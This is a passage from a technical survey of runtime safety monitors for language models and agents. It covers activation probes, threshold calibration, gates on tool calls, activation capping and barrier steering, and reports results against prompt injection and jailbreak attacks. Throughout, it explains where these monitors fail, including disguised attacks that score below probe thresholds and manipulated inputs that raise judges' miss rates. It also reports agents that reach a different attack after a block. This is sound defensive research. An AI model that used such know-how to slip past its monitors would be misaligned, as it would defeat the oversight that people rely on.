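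A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This is possible because AUROC compares all pairs of examples, while a strict limit on false alarms puts the threshold above nearly all the safe scores. If a few safe attempts score very high, the threshold may be above every unsafe score too.

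Counting by case also makes the limit harder to meet. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one.

Thresholds also failed to carry over to new tasks. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, was supposed to raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases but raised them in 18.7%. If the new tasks resembled those used to set the threshold, a rate at least this high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

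Setting a strict threshold takes a fair amount of data. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of safe cases to raise false alarms and sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent safe cases. The threshold is too low if all $m$ scores fall below the level that 5% of safe cases exceed, which has probability $0.95^m$. To keep this risk under 5%, $m$ must be at least 59. In a test with web agents, Gao had only 23 safe cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm limit, so the monitor raised no alarms, although its AUROC was 0.87.

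Probes did better on single requests. Monitors that combined activations with text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 on two datasets. At the 5% limit, they detected 64% of the target cases on the first dataset, compared with 38% for a monitor that used only the text, and 72% on the second.

The results on agents come from one layer of one small model, and Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases in AgentDojo but had 38. Ten attempts at a task also differ from one long run with many steps, so a developer who wants to stop an agent at the first alarm would have to choose the threshold using complete multi-step runs.

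### The policy these systems enforce

Anthropic's January system enforces the policy that the model must stop writing once $z_{\text{final}}$ exceeds a threshold. This is a safety property, and a security automaton for it needs to store little more than the moving average and the text so far. Google's system enforces a similar policy on the prompt. The fallback in Fable 5 makes the monitor an edit automaton, because the monitor inserts another model's answer.

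These policies all differ from what the companies intend. For example, Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 allow users to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often search compiled programs. As with GAVEL, the monitor enforces the boundary it learned from its training examples.

Lowering the threshold makes the enforced policy stricter, since every run that passes at a low threshold also passes at a higher one. Anthropic does this with its wider safety margin. But the monitor would be sound for the intended policy only if the threshold were below the score of every harmful run, including attacks nobody has tried yet. At the threshold Google's researchers chose, 42% of the disguised attacks scored too low to trigger the probe.

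## What can be guaranteed when the monitor makes mistakes

Developers may be able to limit a monitor's errors even if they can't eliminate them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, July 2026) works out which limits are possible for gates on an agent's tool calls. Before each call, a judge, usually a language model, scores how likely the call is to break a policy, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold.

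Most of the mathematics also applies to a probe on activations, because it holds for any score that is available before the action takes effect. The theorem about perfect predicates carries over if the gate blocks the next token or tool call and not the activation itself. The results about feedback apply to probes whenever the model continues after an intervention. The measured error rates don't carry over, because Ray's judges read text rather than activations.

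### When the predicates are perfect

If its predicates are always right, a gate that decides before each irreversible action can enforce exactly the satisfiable safety properties that its memory can track, as explained earlier. Ray gives a short proof that it can enforce nothing else. If a policy isn't a safety property, some run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still turn into a compliant run. A transparent gate therefore has to allow every step, and so it allows the whole violating run.

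Even with perfect predicates, a policy language can be too expressive to check in advance. If rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. Ray proves that an algorithm can decide this for a simpler language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The simpler language can express spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending messages after the user revokes access. It doesn't help with rules that require judgment, such as the one about personal information.

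### The best trade-off between misses and false alarms

Let $I$ be the information that a gate has about an action. For any miss rate $\beta$, there is a lowest false alarm rate that a rule using only $I$ can achieve:

$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min\{\text{false alarm rate of } r : r \text{ uses only } I \text{ and misses at most } \beta\}$$

Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule blocks the observations that are most likely under violations relative to compliant actions.

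| Signal | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| medium | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |
| low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

Blocking only actions rated "high" gives a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Blocking those rated "medium" as well gives a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The gate can also achieve rates in between by blocking a random fraction of the "medium" actions. Blocking 88% of them gives a miss rate of 8% and a false alarm rate of 17.8%.

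No program that receives only this signal can do better, even by taking votes or applying elaborate rules, because it cannot distinguish one "medium" action from another. An added probe might flag some of the "medium" actions, amounting to 22% of all violations and 3% of all compliant actions. A gate that blocks "high" and flagged "medium" actions would still miss 8% of violations, but its false alarm rate would drop from 17.8% to 5%.

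Whether activations count as richer information depends on what the gate already has. Gao proves that they add nothing for an observer who has the complete input, knows the model and has unlimited computing power, because that observer could compute the activations from the input. Real text monitors are far more limited, and adding activations improved detection on two datasets of single requests. With agents facing planted instructions, however, the text monitor and the one that combined text with activations detected the same 22 of 38 unsafe cases at a target false alarm rate of 10%.

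The theorem also concerns the best possible rule, and a particular judge may do worse with extra information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model judge that approves the coding agent's commands in place of the user. The judge sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the judge got worse at recognizing actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

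Ray tested this ability with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted text. A judge that saw only the call would have to guess. Given the context, a judge with half a billion weights still did no better than chance. One with 3 billion ranked 56% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, and one with 7 billion ranked 97%.

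Anthropic's gate shows how a developer can choose a balance between false alarms and misses. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reads the same text but reasons before deciding. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that users hadn't authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

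### Errors over a whole run

Suppose an agent attempts 20 payments that all break the policy, and the gate misses each one with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one payment gets through is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^H = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. To keep this chance to 5%, the gate could miss only 0.26% of violations. If each step has only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the risk with the original gate is 9.5%.

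The result depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. If they all come from one blind spot, the gate may miss either every payment in a run or none, and the risk of at least one miss stays at 5%. At the other extreme, if no run contains two misses, the 20 chances of 5% add up to 100%, so every run contains one miss.

The tokens a probe scores aren't steps in this sense. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, particularly after smoothing, so their errors aren't independent. Instructions for making a weapon also take hundreds of tokens, and an alarm at an early one can prevent most of the harm, so a longer violation may be easier to catch. The formula applies when every miss does harm by itself, as with the payments.

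False alarms accumulate over the steps of a run in the same way, as they did over Gao's repeated attempts.

### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration uses examples to choose a threshold that limits one kind of error, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ray's version limits misses. For a target miss rate $\delta$, the developer

1. collects $n$ violating actions and has the judge score them,
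2. sorts the scores from lowest to highest,
3. computes $k = \lfloor (n+1)\delta \rfloor$, rounding down to a whole number,
4. sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, or blocks everything if $k = 0$.

If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the violation only if its score takes one of the lowest $k$ places, which happens with probability $k/(n+1)$, at most $\delta$.

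With 99 examples and a 5% target, $k$ is 5. With 18 examples, $k$ is 0, so the gate blocks everything. This meets the target because the gate never allows anything it should have blocked. The developer needs at least 19 examples before the gate can allow anything.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a stronger guarantee that holds for nearly every such set. The difference is large with few examples. With 19 examples, the threshold is the lowest score among them, and there is a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) that the gate's true miss rate exceeds 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 examples, the same number that Gao derived for false alarms.

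Longer runs need more examples if the developer calibrates each step separately. To keep the chance of any miss in 20 steps to 5%, they can calibrate each step to a 0.25% chance of a miss, which takes at least 399 example violations. Treating each whole run as one example avoids splitting the 5% across steps, and 19 runs can be enough, but they have to resemble the runs the agent will produce in use.

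A developer can instead limit false alarms, as Schirmer and colleagues do for monitors that read an answer while the model writes it. With too few examples, the monitor then never fires. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) limits both false alarms and missed failures for a probe on a robot model's activations. Its procedure tests a set of thresholds and sets none if no threshold meets both limits. *CORA* (2026), which gates agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed. If far fewer than 1% of the proposed actions are harmful, a gate can meet a 1% limit by allowing everything.

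Calibration can't make up for a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model's solutions to mathematics problems, allowing false alarms on about 30% of the correct ones. Monitors that used scores from a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. Monitors that used the probabilities the small model had assigned to its own tokens, which required no extra computation, caught about half.

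### Twenty-three judges

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. Of these, 97 came from ordinary user tasks and 35 from attackers. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrating each judge on one half and testing it on the other.

With a 5% target for missed violations, all 23 gates blocked everything, because that target requires at least 19 violations and half of the 35 is fewer than that. With a 10% target, the gate that used Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, missed only 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 14%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test doesn't show that the gate met the target.

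The shortage of examples fully explains the result at 5% and probably part of the result at 10%. With 17 or 18 examples and a 10% target, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single harmless-looking violation can make the gate block most harmless instructions too. In a simulation of 20-step runs with an invented judge whose scores separated violations from harmless cases well, 4.9% of runs were unsafe at a 5% target. The judge's quality also matters. On 60 mostly hand-written tool calls with a 10% target, a judge with half a billion weights blocked every harmless call, while one with 7 billion blocked 3%.

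These instructions also came without the conversation and tool results that a gate on a real agent could use, so the figures apply only to judges without that context.

### Manipulated inputs

The conformal guarantee covers violations that resemble the calibration examples. An attacker who manipulates what the judge reads breaks this condition, and the plain guarantee no longer holds. If manipulation can raise the miss rate at any step by at most $\eta$, the limit on unsafe runs rises from $\delta$ to

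$$\delta + H\eta$$

With 20 steps, a 5% limit and an $\eta$ of 1%, the new limit is 25%. A developer who knew $\eta$ could compensate by calibrating each step to $\delta/H - \eta$. But in this example $\delta/H$ is 0.25%, so the calibration target is negative and the procedure can only block everything.

In Ray's test, one fixed manipulation raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. This shows how large $\eta$ can be at that threshold, but the guarantee needs an upper bound on $\eta$ that covers every possible manipulation. Ray lists finding such a bound for reworded text as an open problem. Judge errors don't affect rules that a program can check exactly, such as a cap on transfers, because checking them doesn't involve the judge.

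Probes have the same weakness, since changing the text changes the activations. Google's probe missed far more of the disguised attacks than of the short ones, so a threshold calibrated on short attacks would have given no assurance about disguised ones.

### What the agent does after a block

An agent often tries something else after a gate blocks an action. In Claude Code, the gate returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The user takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms are less disruptive when the agent can continue after them. If each one ended the session, long tasks would be impractical. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

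It also means a developer can't use runs without a gate to predict how the gate will perform. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that each make two proposals, and a judge that gives every proposal the same score. Each agent's first proposal is a violation half the time, and its second is always harmless if the gate allows the first. If the gate blocks the first, agent A's second proposal is still harmless, but agent B's is a violation half the time.

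To prevent every violation, the gate has to block both agents' first proposals. It can then allow A's second proposal but has to block B's. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless proposals per run for A and 1 for B. The two agents behave identically without the gate, so testing them without it cannot reveal this difference.

If the developer knows how the agent responds to a block, an algorithm can find the best gate. Ray did this for another invented agent, whose second proposal was much more likely to be a violation if the first had received a high score. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, the best gate with memory of the first score blocked 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate without this memory and 1.14 for the best single threshold.

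Feedback also undermines calibration, because the violations an agent proposes after a block may not resemble the calibration examples. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly notes that a threshold calibrated under one automatic controller isn't directly valid for the next.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for developers who have data from a version of the agent they know to be safe. The method weights each recorded action by the probability that the new version would choose it, divided by the probability that the safe version would, and limits that ratio to keep the estimated risk acceptable. This works because the developer can calculate both probabilities. But the method can reweight only what was recorded, so data from runs without a gate can't show how the agent reacts when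 an action is refused.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study comparing Anthropic's gate with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one approval request in which a clearly dangerous command had replaced the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the gate blocked 89%. This is strong evidence that the gate recognizes dangerous commands better than people who are clicking through prompts, but the study didn't test what happens when an agent has to continue after a block.

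Ray tested gates on a running agent, a small open-weight model that attempted AgentDojo tasks while reading planted instructions. Each row of the table covers 949 runs. The two gates used different thresholds and different judges, so the table doesn't show which size of judge is better.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion weights | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
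| Judge with 3 billion weights | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly stopped attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, which made up more than half of the runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of the calls on these tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26% to 16%. The lighter gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

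When 389 of these runs were repeated with and without the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5, blocking one call had apparently led the agent to a different attack. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Gemma-2-9B also did poorly on a running agent. At a threshold that blocked 35% of the calls in the banking tasks, successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which may also be due to chance.

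Intervening can do harm even when the monitor is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict when an agent would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining several facts, undoing actions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% but barely changed another's.

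Three numbers determine the effect: the share $p$ of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, the share $r$ of those failures that intervention rescues, and the share $d$ of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

In a simulation of household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate, and the best variant in the full test gained 2.8. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same intervention would have lowered the success rate by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these three rates before deployment by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention.

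## Activation capping and barrier steering: monitors that rewrite activations

The probes on deployed models stop an answer and the gates on tool calls refuse an action, but a monitor can also alter an event and let the run continue. A monitor on activations does this by overwriting a vector between two layers, so later layers compute with the new vector. Two methods from early 2026, activation capping and BarrierSteer, work this way, and both include a mathematical statement about the vectors they produce. The theory of monitors that edit events is older and was first developed for ordinary programs.

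### Suppressing and inserting events

Schneider's automaton detects a bad run and stops it. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) described monitors that instead transform the actions a program attempts into the actions the outside world observes. An insertion automaton can add actions, a suppression automaton can drop actions without ending the program, and an edit automaton can do both.

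Bauer and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can still enforce only safety properties if it has to pass on each action of a compliant run immediately and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. Suppose a run violates the policy so far, but a later action would repair it. The monitor has to pass on the latest action because the repair may come next. If the program then does nothing more, the run still violates the policy.

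Extra information about the program helps a monitor. For example, if every run ends with an explicit "stop" event, the monitor can wait for that event and insert any missing actions before it, such as releasing a file that the program still holds.

Delay helps too. Three years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a monitor that pretends to carry out the program's actions while holding them back. It releases them as soon as the run so far complies. They proved that this works for what they call infinite renewal properties. A policy $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ is one of these if, for every infinite run $\sigma$,

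$$\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma) \iff \hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma[..i]) \text{ for infinitely many } i$$

The empty run must also comply, and a program must be able to check any finite run.

On a compliant run, the monitor keeps reaching points where all actions so far comply, so it eventually releases every action. If the run violates the property, the monitor releases nothing after the last such point. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that takes any action must eventually carry out an audit.

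### A payment that needs a confirmation

*What Can Be Enforced?* illustrates the gain with the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A run that ends with an unconfirmed payment violates this policy, but a later confirmation repairs the violation, so the policy is not a safety property. An edit automaton enforces it by holding back the payment.

| Program attempts | Monitor releases | Still held back |
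|---|---|---|
| read balance | read balance | nothing |
| pay | nothing | pay |
| write log entry | nothing | pay, write log entry |
| confirm | pay, write log entry, confirm | nothing |
| pay | nothing | pay |
| (program ends) | nothing | pay, for good |

The log entry has to wait as well, since releasing it early would change the order of events.

Under this policy, one confirmation can cover several earlier payments. If each payment needed its own, buffering could fail. A program might make payment 2 before confirmation 1, payment 3 before confirmation 2, and so on forever. Every payment would eventually be confirmed, but at least one would always be waiting, so the monitor would release nothing. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem for resources that a program opens and must eventually close. An edit automaton can enforce that policy for one resource but not for two.

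Buffering also requires that nothing outside the monitor has to react to the held action. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

If a gate allows an irreversible payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come, so it isn't transparent. *What Can Be Enforced?* concludes that such gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. Inserting the confirmation doesn't always help, because a monitor can't forge one that requires someone else's private key.

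A monitor can hold back text more easily than money. Frost treats the filter that withholds the last chunk of a forbidden pair as part of this tradition. A system that held back entire answers could also enforce the rule that tax advice must come with a referral to an accountant. It would release the answer once the referral appeared, or add one itself, but then users could no longer read the answer as the model writes it.

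### Checks inside the program

A monitor can be inlined in a program instead of running beside it. A tool writes the checks into the program's code before it runs, for example by placing a test of the address in front of every instruction that writes to memory. Bauer and colleagues cite work by Erlingsson and Schneider, who inlined policies ranging from memory isolation on Pentium processors to Java's check on which code has requested a sensitive operation. These inlined monitors could run any code in response to a violation, so they could repair a step as well as forbid it. Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with program rewriting, which includes inlining.

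Similarly, a developer who edits activations adds a few lines to the forward pass, the computation that leads from the tokens so far to the next one. Every token's vector passes through the chosen point, so the added code runs on all of them. Inlining a policy about sending messages is harder, because a program may have many ways to send one.

The edit also gives the monitor more control than stopping the run would. It replaces the vector before the next layer uses it, so the vector that layer receives becomes what Basin and colleagues call a controllable event.

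After a monitor edits an activation vector, later layers keep adding to it and may move it back. This differs from an ordinary program, where a write to memory doesn't happen if an inlined check prevents it.

### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is the direction along which Lu and colleagues pushed models away from their usual assistant character. To find it, they chose 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and hive, and had each model answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. Another model judged how fully the answers played the role. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation over the fully played roles from the average over ordinary answers. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lie towards the assistant end of the axis, while bard and ghost lie towards the other end.

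A model's position on this axis changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. Coding may not keep models there in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined coding sessions of thousands of steps and found that the assistant's character drifted in models from several developers.

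Lu and colleagues tested whether the position predicts harm. They generated 2,750 opening exchanges in which Qwen 3 32B, a model with public weights, or one of the other test models played a role, and they asked 440 harmful questions after each opening. The correlation between the position during the opening and the share of harmful answers afterwards was 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that the position accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in that share.

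Harmfulness also depends on the role itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the models gave more harmful answers as a demon. Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end of the axis, so distance from that end is a risk factor. The axis also may not be the only sensible choice. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the unique direction for the assistant.

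### Capping the projection

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. At a chosen layer, it applies the update

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation onto it, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Despite the name, the cap is a minimum.

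With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h = (2, 0)$ and $\tau = 2.0$, the projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0 = 1.2$, which is 0.8 below $\tau$. The minimum in the formula is therefore $-0.8$, so the update adds $0.8v = (0.48, 0.64)$ and gives $h = (2.48, 0.64)$. The new projection is $1.488 + 0.512 = 2.0$, and the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ has not changed. If the original projection were 2.7, the minimum would be 0 and the update would leave $h$ unchanged.

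For any activation, the projection after the update is

$$\langle h, v\rangle - \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0) = \max(\langle h, v\rangle,\ \tau)$$

This is never below $\tau$, so the cap is sound for the condition that the projection at this layer is at least $\tau$. It is also transparent because it leaves any activation that already meets the condition unchanged. Apart from rounding errors, both properties hold for every input, including new kinds of attack. But they depend on the length of $v$. If $v$ had length 2, the update would raise the projection by four times the shortfall.

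The next layer can lower the projection again, and Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The condition then holds at each of these layers. If a run already meets the condition at all of them, capping doesn't change it.

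To set the threshold, the researchers recorded projections while the models answered as themselves and in other roles, then tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and they report that it is roughly the average projection of ordinary assistant answers. Those answers lie at the high end of the axis, so the percentiles are presumably counted down from that end.

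A threshold at the average is strict. Many ordinary answers must fall below it, so the cap probably edits the model's activations constantly. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes capping as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone, and this may be true even if the activations are edited that often.

### Harmful answers that met the condition

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

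Without capping, prompts of this kind drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked similar questions directly. A 60% relative reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks successful. Each of those harmful answers met the enforced condition at every capped layer and every token.

This is possible because the cap controls only one direction among thousands. A model can explain ransomware while sounding like a consultant. Several uncapped layers also follow the last capped one, and their output affects which token the model chooses.

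The cap had little effect on the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved them slightly. The researchers used the same tests to choose the settings, so the results may slightly understate the harm to the models' abilities. None of the four tests includes fiction or role-play, which a cap on persona seems most likely to disrupt. In one trial conversation, capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker of insider information, but it refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives.

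Other trial conversations had no attacker. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered something new about AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. Unmodified Qwen encouraged the belief. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, the model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. These are individual cases in which language models or researchers played the users, so they illustrate what capping can do but don't measure how often it works.

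What the projection means also depends on whether the token is the model's or the user's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated such a conversation with the cap switched on only while Qwen was writing. The projection stayed near the assistant end in the model's own answers. On the user's messages, it was largely the same as without the cap, which suggests that the model uses the axis to represent the user on those tokens. Treating a low projection on a user's message as a change in the model's character could therefore make a monitor's output wrong.

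### The safety polytope

Capping imposes one linear limit. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, had earlier imposed many, learned from examples that carry only the label "safe" or "unsafe". A small added layer first turns the activation $h$ into a list of features $f(h)$, most of them zero. The activation counts as safe if

$$\phi_k \cdot f(h) \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

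where training sets the weights $\phi_k$ and the limits $\xi_k$. Each limit cuts the space of features along a flat surface, and the region that remains is a polytope, a many-sided solid in many dimensions. Although the labels didn't mention types of harm, some surfaces came to specialize. One responded mainly to sexual content and another to bullying.

When an activation lies outside the polytope, the monitor searches for the nearest one that satisfies every limit. The added layer rules out a simple formula like the one for capping, so Chen and colleagues use a few steps of an approximate search. The search may end before it reaches the polytope, so the method, unlike the cap, is not sound even for its own internal condition. It does not change activations already inside the polytope.

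Steering still cut the share of successful attacks on Ministral-8B, a small model with public weights, from 56% to 3%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed (63.4% before and 63.3% after). Refusing every request that the polytope classified as unsafe lowered the score to 28.5%, so the polytope must have misclassified many harmless exam questions. Steering did far less damage on those questions than refusing them.

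Under attack, however, steered Ministral-8B often wrote incoherent text. Some of the blocked attacks may have failed because the model had stopped making sense.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found that a cone, which has an axis and an angle, tends to work better than a flat surface for some categories of harm.

### Barriers from control theory

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat surfaces with curved ones and the search with a formula. It relies on control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits.

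A barrier function $b$ is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. For a car heading towards a wall, $b$ can be the distance to the wall. The controller has to ensure that

$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, the car may approach at 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. It never hits the wall. If a state is already unsafe, the same condition forces $b$ to rise.

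Nobody can write a formula for the distance to a harmful answer the way an engineer can for the distance to a wall. Tran and colleagues therefore train small neural networks to act as barriers, using activations from safe and unsafe answers. They label every token of an unsafe answer "unsafe", even the tokens in a harmless opening paragraph. The weighting in Anthropic's probe was meant to avoid this kind of misleading label.

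The method treats the change from the previous token's vector $h_{t-1}$ to the current one $h_t$ as a movement. If $b(h_t)$ is negative, it looks for the movement $u$ closest to the original one that meets the barrier condition:

$$\min_u \|u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $b$ at $h_t$, the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. With one barrier, the solution has a closed form. The corrected vector is

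$$h_t' = h_t + \frac{\max\big(0,\ -\alpha\, b(h_t) - g \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1})\big)}{\|g\|^2}\; g$$

To handle several barriers, Tran and colleagues merge them into

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

which is never larger than the smallest $b_k(h)$. If $B$ is at least zero, every barrier is too. The formula for one barrier then works for $B$. On Qwen2-1.5B, a correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for the polytope's search with 100 steps.

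### One linear barrier

The condition from the capping example can also serve as a barrier, $b(h) = \langle h, v\rangle - 2$, whose gradient is $v$. If the current projection is 1.2, then $b$ is $-0.8$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the projection must be at least $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ higher than at the previous token.

| Projection at previous token | Current projection | After barrier steering | After capping |
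|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.68 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the projection has fallen by 1.4 when it should have risen by 0.08, so the formula adds $1.48v$. This makes the vector safe but moves it nearly twice as far as the cap does. In the third row, the corrected vector is still on the unsafe side. In the last row, the projection is already rising fast enough, so the method does not change the vector, even though it is unsafe.

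Unlike the cap, which restricts where the vector ends up, the barrier condition restricts how the vector moves from one token to the next. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the vector into the safe region. With a single linear barrier, one correction is enough whenever the previous vector was safe, as in the second row.

Even this is only approximate when the barrier is curved. The formula always satisfies the inequality in the quadratic program, but the gradient describes the barrier only close to $h_t$, and the correction may move the activation much further. Activations also do not change smoothly from token to token, because each new vector depends on which token the model has just chosen.

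Tran and colleagues prove that, if a local linear approximation is good enough, each correction moves an unsafe vector towards the safe region and multiplies the violation by at most $e^{-\alpha}$. Their main tests use an $\alpha$ of 0.01, which guarantees a reduction of about 1% per correction, so halving a violation could take about 69 corrections. The method works much faster than this in practice, so the theorem explains little of its success.

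All of this concerns the learned barrier. If it assigns a positive value to an activation that leads to a harmful answer, the method leaves that activation unchanged. Even a perfect barrier at one layer wouldn't prevent every harmful answer, because later layers and the choice of token can still produce harmful text. Tran and colleagues say that their method gives no worst-case guarantee.

### Attacks on the steered models

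Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful requests and tested them on 80 others, using nine standard attack methods in the main tests. They also ran an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. This attack was not used in training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Standard, no defence | Standard, polytope | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
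|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

In Tran and colleagues' tests, the polytope did much worse on Ministral-8B than the 3% Chen and colleagues had reported. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to testing only on requests absent from training, whereas some earlier tests included training requests. If they are right, a learned region can protect well against requests seen in training but much less well against new ones.

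The curved barriers seem to help with more than detection. When the researchers used them on Gemma-2-9B only to decide when to steer, the standard attacks still succeeded 18% of the time if steering added a fixed vector and 12.5% of the time if it removed a fixed direction.

Barriers for different harms can also be combined. With 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, the share of harmful answers from Qwen2-1.5B fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier. Part of this gain may come from larger corrections. The merged barrier's value can be lower than the smallest individual value by up to $\ln K / \kappa$, or 264 in this test ($K = 14$, $\kappa = 0.01$), and the correction grows as the value becomes more negative.

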